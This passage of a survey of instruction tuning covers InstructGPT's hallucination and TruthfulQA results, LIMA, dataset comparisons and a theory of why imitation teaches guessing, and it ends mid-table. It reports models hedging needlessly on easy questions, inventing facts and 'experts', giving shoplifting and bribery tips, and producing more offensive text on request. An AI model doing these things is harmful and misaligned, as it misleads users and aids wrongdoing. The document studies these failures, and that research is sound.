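According to OpenAI, on prompts that supply a text, labelers found something made up in 41.4% of GPT-3's outputs, 7.8% of those from the SFT models, which were trained on demonstrations alone, and 17.2% of InstructGPT's, with the three sizes combined. The SFT models' rate was about four fifths lower than GPT-3's, and InstructGPT's was more than twice the SFT models'. The paper's list of main findings omits the SFT models and gives 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. Read alone, that list would suggest that human feedback roughly halved closed-domain hallucination.

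The difference has several possible explanations. About 27% of the demonstration prompts were closed-domain, compared with 19% of the prompts used for rankings. InstructGPT was also trained less on these closed-domain demonstrations, because it started from the separate two-epoch SFT run. The gap therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning undid what the model had learned from demonstrations.

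Length probably matters too. Labelers marked a whole response as containing a hallucination or not, so a longer response had more chances to fail. If each claim had a 3% chance of being invented, a response with three claims would contain at least one invention about 9% of the time, and a response with six claims about 17% of the time. Doubling the length could therefore produce a gap like the one between SFT and InstructGPT even if each claim were equally reliable, so the published rates can't distinguish a lower rate of invention per claim from shorter responses.

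The zucchini recipe shows how an answer that looks more helpful can be less faithful. InstructGPT turned it into a list with quantities, including a pound of ground beef, eight ounces of mushrooms and a quarter cup of ketchup, none of which the recipe specified. It also added a baking time. The labeler's demonstration had no quantities, but many shoppers would prefer a list that has them, and a labeler who ranks outputs by helpfulness might rank InstructGPT's list higher because of the invented ones. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to explain InstructGPT's higher rate, because the rankings compare whole responses and do not include reasons.

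### Fewer falsehoods, few more useful answers

For questions about the world, the study used *TruthfulQA*, which counts a noncommittal answer as truthful. Ouyang and colleagues report the share of true answers and the share that were both true and informative. Subtracting one from the other gives the share that were true but uninformative. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, each prompted with six sample questions and answers:

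| Type of answer | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| True but uninformative | 3.3% | 24.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Not true | 71.6% | 48.5% | 24.5% | 28.8% |

SFT raised the share of true answers from 28.4% to 51.5%, but nearly all of that increase came from answers that told the user nothing. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 2 percentage points, though the smaller models gained about 7 points on this combined measure. In OpenAI's announcement, which gives a single *TruthfulQA* score for each stage, SFT scored slightly below GPT-3, at 0.206 against 0.224.

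Replacing a falsehood with an uninformative answer is an improvement for someone who would have believed the falsehood. It is more valuable if the model withholds only the answers it would have got wrong. The team also repeated the test with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, which gives some evidence on this. The SFT model's true answers rose to 85.2%, while its true and informative answers fell from 27.1% to 20.6%. If every false answer counts as an attempt, 36% of its attempts were correct without the instruction and 58% with it. For GPT-3, the same calculation gives 26% and 30%. The SFT model was therefore much better at using the instruction to drop false answers, though it also lost about a quarter of its true and informative ones. This suggests it had some usable information about which answers were doubtful, but didn't apply all of it without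 the instruction.

The figures for the models trained with reinforcement learning are too high. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings scored the answers, and Evans, Lin and Hilton, who developed *TruthfulQA*, found that it overestimated both the truthfulness and the informativeness of InstructGPT. It had predicted human truthfulness ratings with about 90% accuracy for earlier models, but InstructGPT wrote differently. Its long answers usually mentioned some concrete claim without necessarily asserting it, and the scoring model apparently rated them as informative for that reason. InstructGPT also hedged often, and the scoring model rated hedged answers favorably because such answers had tended to be truthful in its training data. Some of the hedges were bogus, such as saying that a question is hard to settle because the answer depends on factors that do not make it hard.

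Two of the benchmark's developers pointed out the problem to Ouyang and colleagues, who report that the models trained with reinforcement learning showed "small but significant improvements" over GPT-3 in human ratings. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size. The paper's introduction originally said that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the conference version says "more often."

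The correction makes the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning over demonstrations much less certain. It may also affect the SFT scores, since the same scoring model produced them. However, Evans and colleagues trace the errors to long, heavily hedged answers, and a model trained on 18-token demonstrations is less likely to have written many of those. The split between informative and uninformative answers is probably roughly right for SFT, but it is weak evidence without human ratings of the same outputs.

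### Losses on other tasks

Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other things, a cost known as the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found such losses on several academic benchmarks. The largest after SFT were in reading comprehension. DROP asks questions that require some counting or arithmetic on a passage, and SQuADv2 mixes ordinary questions about a passage with ones that the passage does not answer. Both give a score out of 100 for how closely the model's words overlap with the reference answer. These are the scores at the largest size, with and without four additional example passages in the prompt:

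| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, SFT lowered the model's DROP score by more than 40%. With examples the loss disappeared, so the model could evidently still do the task. Its answers may have been in a form that overlapped poorly with the reference, which examples would correct. On SQuADv2, a loss of about four points remained. Among the other tasks, French-to-English translation got a little worse and answering a series of questions about a paragraph got a little better.

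Reinforcement learning alone worsened the decline in reading comprehension. To counter this, the team mixed pretraining text into that stage, using eight pretraining examples for every response generated and scored. Training on this text with the ordinary next-token loss pulled the model back toward what it had learned in pretraining. The resulting version, InstructGPT, reversed most of the decline on SQuADv2 and surpassed GPT-3 on a test of everyday reasoning, but still trailed it on DROP and translation. Labelers liked its outputs about as much as those of the version without pretraining text. A simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not work even at 100 times the usual strength.

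The repair, which mixed in pretraining text, may have made InstructGPT less truthful. Its true and informative score on *TruthfulQA* was 68.9%, against 75.2% without the pretraining text. The gap was much wider when the prompt asked the model to answer "no comment" if in doubt (31.5% against 58.8%). These scores also come from the flawed scoring model, but a decline is plausible, since pretraining text contains the misconceptions that the benchmark tests for, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing it in may make some unwanted behaviors more likely.

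Even with reinforcement learning, the computing cost stayed low. The largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining.

### False premises and needless hedging

The finished model had some characteristic faults, such as accepting false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but there were many theories. It attributed a few of them to "some experts," whom it had invented. One theory was that a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. The answer was cautious in tone and noted that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories.

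GPT-3 and InstructGPT were also asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. InstructGPT's answer was better, but it expressed uncertainty about an outcome that is easy to predict.

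Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the two faults have different causes. Few of the training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to challenge them. They attribute the hedging partly to their own instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may then have ranked hedged outputs higher, and the reward model would have learned this preference. If that is right, the excess caution came more from the rankings than from the demonstrations. A cautious tone is also a poor sign of calibration, since the model hedged on a question about a pumpkin but accepted a false premise about socks.

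The instructions for the final evaluation warned against almost exactly this behavior. In their example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the output should reject the premise rather than reply that the matter is unclear. But these instructions were for judges, and the people producing the training data had different priorities.

### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

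In the final evaluation, labelers had to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness, whereas helpfulness came first when they labeled training data. They could still choose an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. The researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they put helpfulness first in training because the alternative raised design questions they were not ready to settle, particularly when a model should refuse a request and how to stop it from refusing innocent ones.

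The change of criteria makes the win rates somewhat more impressive, since InstructGPT won under a stricter rule than the one its training labelers followed. It also limits what the study can show about how demonstrations affect truthfulness. Labelers told to put helpfulness first have a reason to write a plausible answer where more careful labelers would write "I don't know." The SFT results therefore reflect training on demonstrations written under that instruction. Demonstrations written under the evaluators' rule might have produced a more truthful model, or just a more evasive one, but the team did not try them.

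The effect is clearer on harmful requests. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced more questions like it, while InstructGPT answered with suggestions about quiet aisles, switched bar codes and bribing the staff. The researchers attribute this directly to their decision to put helpfulness first.

### Toxic text on request

The toxicity results follow the same pattern. The team gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them already offensive, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic tool for detecting toxic language. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. Without the instruction, their scores were nearly identical. With an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language," InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, while GPT-3 scored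 0.285. The difference was larger at 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261.

The SFT model, by contrast, scored 0.256 under the offensive instruction, lower than GPT-3, and human raters found it the least toxic of the models. But labelers also judged its continuations the least plausible and liked them least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been producing very short or broken text. It may also have followed this instruction less well. Its low toxicity is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations taught restraint. The models trained with reinforcement learning were better at being both respectful and offensive when instructed, as one would expect of models that follow instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following instructions may make a model easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research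 problem.

### Whose intent the model learned

Labelers had to infer what users wanted, so the model learned one small group's inferences. OpenAI's researchers also gave the labelers instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labelers who responded to a demographic survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. Over 96% of the training data was in English.

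Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the second group agreed on about 77%. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person judge each comparison, so the reward model could not directly distinguish a shared preference from one person's taste. This is a particular problem for factual prompts, where one labeler may disagree with the others because only that labeler knows the answer. The researchers told labelers to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked, but this helps only when labelers recognize that they lack it.

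The customers were not typical users either. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees' contacts. Many were building products for other people, whose interests could differ from the customers' own. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer wanting a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible. Labelers did not know where an output would appear, so they could not account for such differences.

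The tests with the second group of labelers show that InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on the people who had trained it, but they are limited evidence because both groups came from the same two vendors. The researchers say only that their method can align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application. That is a weaker claim than alignment with human values, but it is enough to explain why the model was so much more useful to OpenAI's customers.

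### The models that customers used

The InstructGPT that most people knew was a different model from the one in the paper. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, says that the models available to customers used the same human data with a "similar but slightly different training method." The announcement does not describe that method, and many outside researchers assumed it was RLHF.

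*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected this assumption for two widely used models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. According to a reader's comment summarizing OpenAI's later documentation, the company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It then used the paper's reinforcement learning algorithm for text-davinci-003. According to another comment, Jan Leike said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with few if any from base models.

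Results from this period that were based on text-davinci-002 are therefore evidence about a model trained by imitation, even if the study was meant to examine RLHF. They don't cleanly show the effect of human demonstrations either, because part of the model's training data was written by models and selected using human ratings.

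## Experiments that vary the prompts and who writes the responses

In the InstructGPT study, a model trained on hand-written demonstrations beat models trained on far larger collections of academic tasks. The reason is unclear, because the datasets differed in size, variety, response length and author. Later researchers varied these properties more deliberately and found that a small number of examples can teach a model to answer like an assistant, and that changing who writes the responses can matter more than changing where the prompts come from. Most of them measured helpfulness, and those who also tested factual knowledge got mixed results.

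### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote another 200 responses themselves and added 50 examples from an academic collection. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all resembled those of a helpful assistant.

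Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated its response at least as good as that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 65% of prompts, Google's Bard on 58%, Anthropic's Claude on 46% and GPT-4 on 43%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The ranking is now of historical interest, since all the rival responses date from April 2023, but researchers still argue about Zhou and colleagues' explanation for it.

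They called this explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. In a side experiment, LIMA was first trained without multi-turn conversations and failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the team added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. This result fits the hypothesis well, because 30 examples can hardly have taught the model much beyond how to hold a conversation.

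To find out what made the examples effective, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of 2,000 examples and had GPT-3.5 rate the helpfulness of the models' responses from 1 to 6. Models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than those trained on unfiltered ones. They also outscored models trained on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold made no difference to the scores. The researchers concluded that the quality and variety of examples matter, but that adding more examples may not help by itself.

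But the "quality" filter also selected for style. It kept highly rated answers but removed any that had fewer than 1,200 characters or used the first person, so some of the half-point difference may come from length and tone. The two websites also differed in response length as well as variety. In the main training set, wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens, more than three times as many as Stack Exchange answers. The wikiHow articles made up a fifth of LIMA's examples but about half of its response tokens.

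Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tried to define "quality". They scored examples on one simple measure at a time, divided them into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. The best predictor of a useful group was the response ratio, roughly the share of an example that the response takes up. This may simply be because examples with a high response ratio give the model more tokens to learn from at the same total length, if the loss covers only response tokens.

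None of LIMA's tests measured factual accuracy separately. In one of the published conversations, the model credits Neil Armstrong with the first step on the Moon, but later describes Buzz Aldrin stepping out before him. A model that writes in the right style can evidently still get a fact wrong, even one it gave correctly earlier.

### Training on responses alone

If tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, a model might not need to see the instructions at all. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* had already questioned whether better scores on new tasks prove that a model has learned to use instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) then removed the prompts and trained models on responses alone, and the models still learned to follow instructions.

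The researchers then trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems, turning titles into recipes or solving mathematics problems, so the training responses were unsuitable for most requests. This training also led the models to follow instructions for other tasks. The base model must therefore already have learned much of how to match a request with a suitable answer, and training on almost any set of answers makes that ability easier to use.

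This result supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it does not ease concerns about truthfulness. A model trained on answers without their questions is trained to produce text that sounds like an answer, but not directly trained to match a question with a correct answer.

### What more data improves

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that LIMA's plateau depended on how Zhou and colleagues had measured success. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for one task at a time, including mathematics and coding, and scored them on standard benchmarks instead of asking a judge which response was better. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a fitted constant. If b were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about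 15%. This trend can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it differs from LIMA's plateau.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell quickly and had mostly leveled off after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Reasoning errors kept falling as the team added data.

One of their comparisons shows how a judge's preferences can hide this difference. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA-trained model answered 14.7% of problems correctly and the mathematics-trained model 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging instructions, preferred the LIMA-trained model's response 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. Given the gap in accuracy, the mathematics-trained model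 was right and the LIMA-trained model wrong on at least 31.8% of problems. The LIMA-trained model failed to win on only 15.6%, so the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all problems.

The accuracy gap somewhat overstates how much the model learned from the mathematics examples, because they came from the same benchmark as the test and used the same format. The examples may also have made an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one. On questions that require combining several facts, the judge favored the more accurate model, so it does not always put style ahead of accuracy.

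Part of this dispute is about definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no precise meaning in the original claim. They propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

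Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the target. A program's length includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it contains. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

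Nobody can compute the exact minimum program size, so the researchers estimated an upper limit by looking for short programs that worked. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong results on some of these tasks. Base models typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the best scores, while post-trained models needed far less.

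Both sides can be right under this definition, since a little information may produce most of a model's improvement and more may still help. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree. They also did not test factual recall, where one would most expect a short program to fail. Other researchers have looked for evidence in models' internals.

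*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) supports using SFT and reinforcement learning for different purposes. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a minimal amount of SFT that taught only the form of an answer was enough for reinforcement learning to then improve the reasoning. The researchers expect larger models to need even less SFT but have not tested this.

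Experiments with large mixtures of data also show gains from quantity, though not in truthfulness. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that uses 939,344 prompts for SFT. Models trained on smaller samples with the same proportions of each source had lower average scores. As the sample grew, mathematics scores improved greatly, but scores on *TruthfulQA*, the test of popular misconceptions, fell. Replacing the mixture from Tülu 2, the predecessor, with the new one raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.3 to 60.1 but lowered its *TruthfulQA* score from 49.4 to 46.8. The cause is unclear, but the decline with quantity can't come from a change in the mix, because the proportions stayed constant.

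### Why comparing whole datasets is difficult

*How Far Can Camels Go?* describes how Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets. Two of these contain only text that people wrote for use as training data. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, which has about 15,000 prompt-response pairs, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, which includes conversations. ShareGPT consists of conversations with chatbots that users posted online. GPT4-Alpaca has the same instructions as Alpaca, but GPT-4 wrote its responses.

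The table below shows results for six of the datasets. The win rate is against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. The *TruthfulQA* column shows the share of answers that were both true and informative, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Training data | Source of responses | Mean response length (tokens) | Win rate | *TruthfulQA* | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
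| None (base model) | – | – | – | 23.6% | 42.3% |
| FLAN V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 3.2% | 33.4% | 50.6% |
| Dolly | Employees | 91 | 13.7% | 32.9% | 45.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 213 | 58.1% | 48.6% | 43.3% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 56.7% | 46.9% |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 358 | 70.5% | 60.0% | 49.3% |

No dataset was best at everything. FLAN V2 produced the highest MMLU score but the lowest win rate. The low win rate is consistent with how poorly academic datasets did with OpenAI's labelers. People wrote both Dolly and OpenAssistant, but the win rates they produced differ by 44 percentage points, so human-written data should not be treated as a single experimental condition.

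Several differences between the two datasets could explain that gap in win rate, including the writers' motivation or skill. OpenAssistant also has more than twice as many examples, its responses are more than twice as long, and some of its examples have several turns. The topics and the difficulty of the requests may differ too. Comparing the two datasets cannot separate the effects of these differences. Adding more datasets helps only a little, because about half a dozen properties tend to vary together, and a dozen datasets are too few to separate their effects. Matching two datasets on size still leaves the other properties uncontrolled.

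Response length is the most obvious possible explanation for the differences in win rate. Across the datasets, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in the trained model's responses. GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers for their length or because they were more useful. Either way, a high win rate is weak evidence that a dataset taught a model anything besides writing longer answers.

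GPT-4's preferences also conflicted with human ratings in one case. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT-written responses a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-authored datasets (43.4%). But human raters, who judged each response on its own, found more of the larger model's responses acceptable, meaning that they answered the request without significant errors or repetition.

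Mixing datasets can also weaken a useful habit that a model learns from one of them. A model trained on a combination of OpenAssistant, Dolly and two academic collections scored 32.1% on TruthfulQA, far below one trained on OpenAssistant alone. Larger models did not score higher overall. They stated more correct facts, but they also hedged or declined more often, which made their answers less informative.

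### Prompts from real users

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected real user requests for *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded. The dataset contains about a million conversations. In a sample of 1,000, 61.9% of the opening requests were for writing or help with writing, and only 6.3% were for factual information. Training on a typical user's requests therefore gives a model rather little practice in answering factual questions.

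Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an early part of the data. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10, the model averaged 6.35. Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT with the same settings, scored 6.13, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored 6.26. The logs were apparently good enough to train a competitive chatbot without further curation, though the differences in score are small. Vicuna's training prompts also came from real users, so the experiment doesn't test whether such prompts are better than other kinds.

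*Tulu 3* comes closer by removing parts of its training mixture. One run omitted WildChat, and another omitted the "persona" data, for which GPT-4o wrote requests that target particular skills from the viewpoint of invented people. The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter model. PopQA tests factual recall, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate corrected for response length.

| Training data | Average of all tests | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | *TruthfulQA* | PopQA |
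|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 46.8 | 29.3 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 45.2 | 28.9 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 29.4 |

Removing the user conversations lowered scores most on open-ended requests, while removing the persona data lowered them most on IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check. The IFEval result is unsurprising, since the team had generated almost 30,000 persona prompts using that test's 25 types of constraint. Neither change had much effect on factual recall. The drop in the overall average is probably real, since five runs that differed only in their random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. The small changes in *TruthfulQA* are harder to interpret without a similar range for that test. Each removal also took out the responses paired with the prompts and reduced the total amount of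 data.

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, controlled for both. They took opening messages from a million logged chatbot conversations and had recent open-weight models write new responses. Their main competitor was Magpie, a family of datasets in which models wrote the instructions as well. In two comparisons, the same model had written the responses for both datasets and the number of examples was equal. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, and GPT-4 scored it on MT-Bench:

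| Response writer | Examples | Model-written instructions | Users' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

So real users' prompts were still useful in 2025. Selection may explain some of the advantage, because Ma and colleagues reduced their dataset to the right size by keeping the responses that a model rated highest. The advantage also did not hold for every base model. When trained on the full datasets, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored higher with a version of Magpie than with the users' prompts (6.85 against 6.49). However, that version contained two-turn conversations, and the model trained on the users' prompts scored higher on the first turn.

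Together with *Tulu 3*, these experiments suggest that users' prompts are better for general conversation and that prompts written for a particular skill are better for tests of that skill. They give little reason to expect either kind of prompt to make a model more truthful. Ma and colleagues also translated the prompts into Japanese and generated Japanese responses. Models trained on this data followed Japanese instructions much better but still did poorly on requests that required knowledge of Japanese culture.

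### The same prompts with different writers

Ma and colleagues' data also allow a comparison of different response writers on the same prompts. The original conversations came with responses from chatbots of 2023. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 4.15 on MT-Bench when trained on these, and 6.82 when trained on responses from Llama 3.1 405B. Replacing the responses raised the score by more than 2.6 points, while replacing model-written instructions with users' instructions raised it by about 0.6. Similarly, for GPT4-Alpaca, replacing text-davinci-003's responses with GPT-4's while keeping the same instructions tripled the win rate and raised the *TruthfulQA* score by 17 percentage points, but MMLU rose by less than 2.

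Feuer and Hegde (2025) did this on a larger scale in *WILDCHAT-50M*, collecting responses to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open-weight models. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six of these "teachers." Depending on the teacher, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 13% to 41%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, stayed between 29% and 33%. The choice of teacher therefore greatly affected how often a judge preferred the model's responses but barely changed the model's knowledge.

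The teacher's style carried over closely to the student. In answers to 80 test prompts, Qwen 2.5 72B used bold type 741 times and its student used it 808 times. Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331. Strengths on particular benchmarks did not seem to carry over as closely. The better teacher had the better student on only three of six benchmarks, which is what chance would produce, though six benchmarks are too few to rule out some transfer.

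The judge sometimes distinguished accuracy from style. On 5 of the 80 prompts, a student lost to its rival, but its teacher's answer beat the rival's. In four of those cases, the judge gave the student's factual errors as a key reason. Such reversals were rare, and the judge generally favored clear, comprehensive answers.

All six of these teachers were models. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) compares human and model responses to the same prompts and finds that models learn better from the model responses. One explanation is that the models writing the responses are more capable than the people. Another, which the researchers propose and call familiarity, is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written.

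To test this without a stronger teacher, the researchers had Mistral 7B rewrite correct human answers in its own style, leaving out problems where it failed in five attempts. Accuracy was 17.4% after training on 240 of the original answers and 19.6% after training on the rewritten versions. The gain is small and comes from few examples, but it suggests that the wording of a demonstration can affect how well a model learns from it, even when the answer stays correct.

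People also write less uniformly than a single model does. *SCAR* (2024) notes that GPT-3.5 tends to reuse the same structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while human responses come from many writers. GPT-3.5 reliably describes standard algorithms such as merge sort when asked about sorting, but a person may choose Stooge sort, which is notoriously inefficient. A model trained on the human answers therefore has to learn from many styles. Uniform responses make training easier, but presumably also narrow what the model learns to say.

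Current mixtures still include human demonstrations, but few of them. No Robots, a dataset written by paid experts, contributes 9,500 prompts to Tülu 3, and OpenAssistant contributes 7,132. Together they make up less than 2% of the total. *Tulu 3* kept original responses if a person or a leading model had written them, and otherwise generated new ones with GPT-4o. Its experiments left out several parts of the mixture, but none left out No Robots alone, so they don't show what the expert-written responses add.

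### Imitating a better-informed model

In early 2023, small open models trained on ChatGPT's outputs seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT, and many people in the industry hoped that a model trained to imitate a stronger one would also gain its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly.

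About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They rated the best imitation model's response as equal or better about 70% of the time. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before imitation training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on the most data, this rose to 81%, and the share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

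Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell after this broad imitation. The team also tried a narrower kind, training on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

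ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that broad imitation transfers style but not factual knowledge, and that crowdworkers often miss the errors. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that raters overlook mistakes in assertive responses.

The figures are a less clear measure of how much the models knew, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference. A model that has learned to write conversationally can lose points for wording, while a model trained on answers of a few words has an advantage. Some of the loss and some of the gain may therefore reflect format rather than knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that a conflict between conversational training and the tests caused the declines.

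Format may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by 7 points, while Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement from similar data. Gudibande and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, which show even a base model how to answer. Wang and colleagues used none, so their gain may come from the model learning how to answer the test questions. The large improvement on *TruthfulQA* from the same conversations may also be consistent with the decline on Natural Questions, because a model can copy ChatGPT's habit of rejecting popular misconceptions without learning more of the obscure facts that ordinary questions require.

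If pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, a better-informed writer's answers may draw on facts that the model lacks. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training on such answers could teach the model to guess. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not test it, because they did not distinguish between answers that the base model had already learned and those it had not. Later researchers made that distinction, including in the LIMA and OpenAssistant data.

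## Theory: why copying a person's answers can teach a model to guess

Gudibande and colleagues warned that training on a better-informed writer's answers could teach a model to guess. The argument behind that warning predates ChatGPT and applies even if every demonstration is true. People who write demonstrations usually answer when they know the answer and decline when they don't. A model trained on their responses learns how often they answer and in what tone, but it has no access to what they knew. If they had information that the model lacks, it will learn to answer questions that it should decline.

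### The argument in numbers

Suppose a demonstrator correctly answers 95% of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest. The model has learned the answers to 60% of the questions, and it cannot identify the ones the demonstrator could not answer.

Now consider the 40% that the model does not know. The demonstrator answered 95% of these too. The probability of a full response is the probability of answering at all, multiplied by the probability of that particular answer, so the loss has a separate part for each. If q is the model's probability of answering, the average loss for the decision to answer is

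−0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.95, where it is about 0.20. A model that answered only 5% of these questions would have a loss of about 2.85. The part for the particular answer is large because the model hasn't learned that answer, but it doesn't depend on q, so the model can't reduce it by abstaining more often.

So the best imitation guesses on 38 of every 100 questions. If 2% of those guesses are right, about 37% of all its responses are false. It outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the demonstrator did, but mostly to questions it could have answered.

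The reverse case is a demonstrator who can answer only 60% of the questions and a model that knows 95%. The model then learns to withhold much of what it knows:

| | Right | False | "I don't know" | Known answers withheld (included in previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
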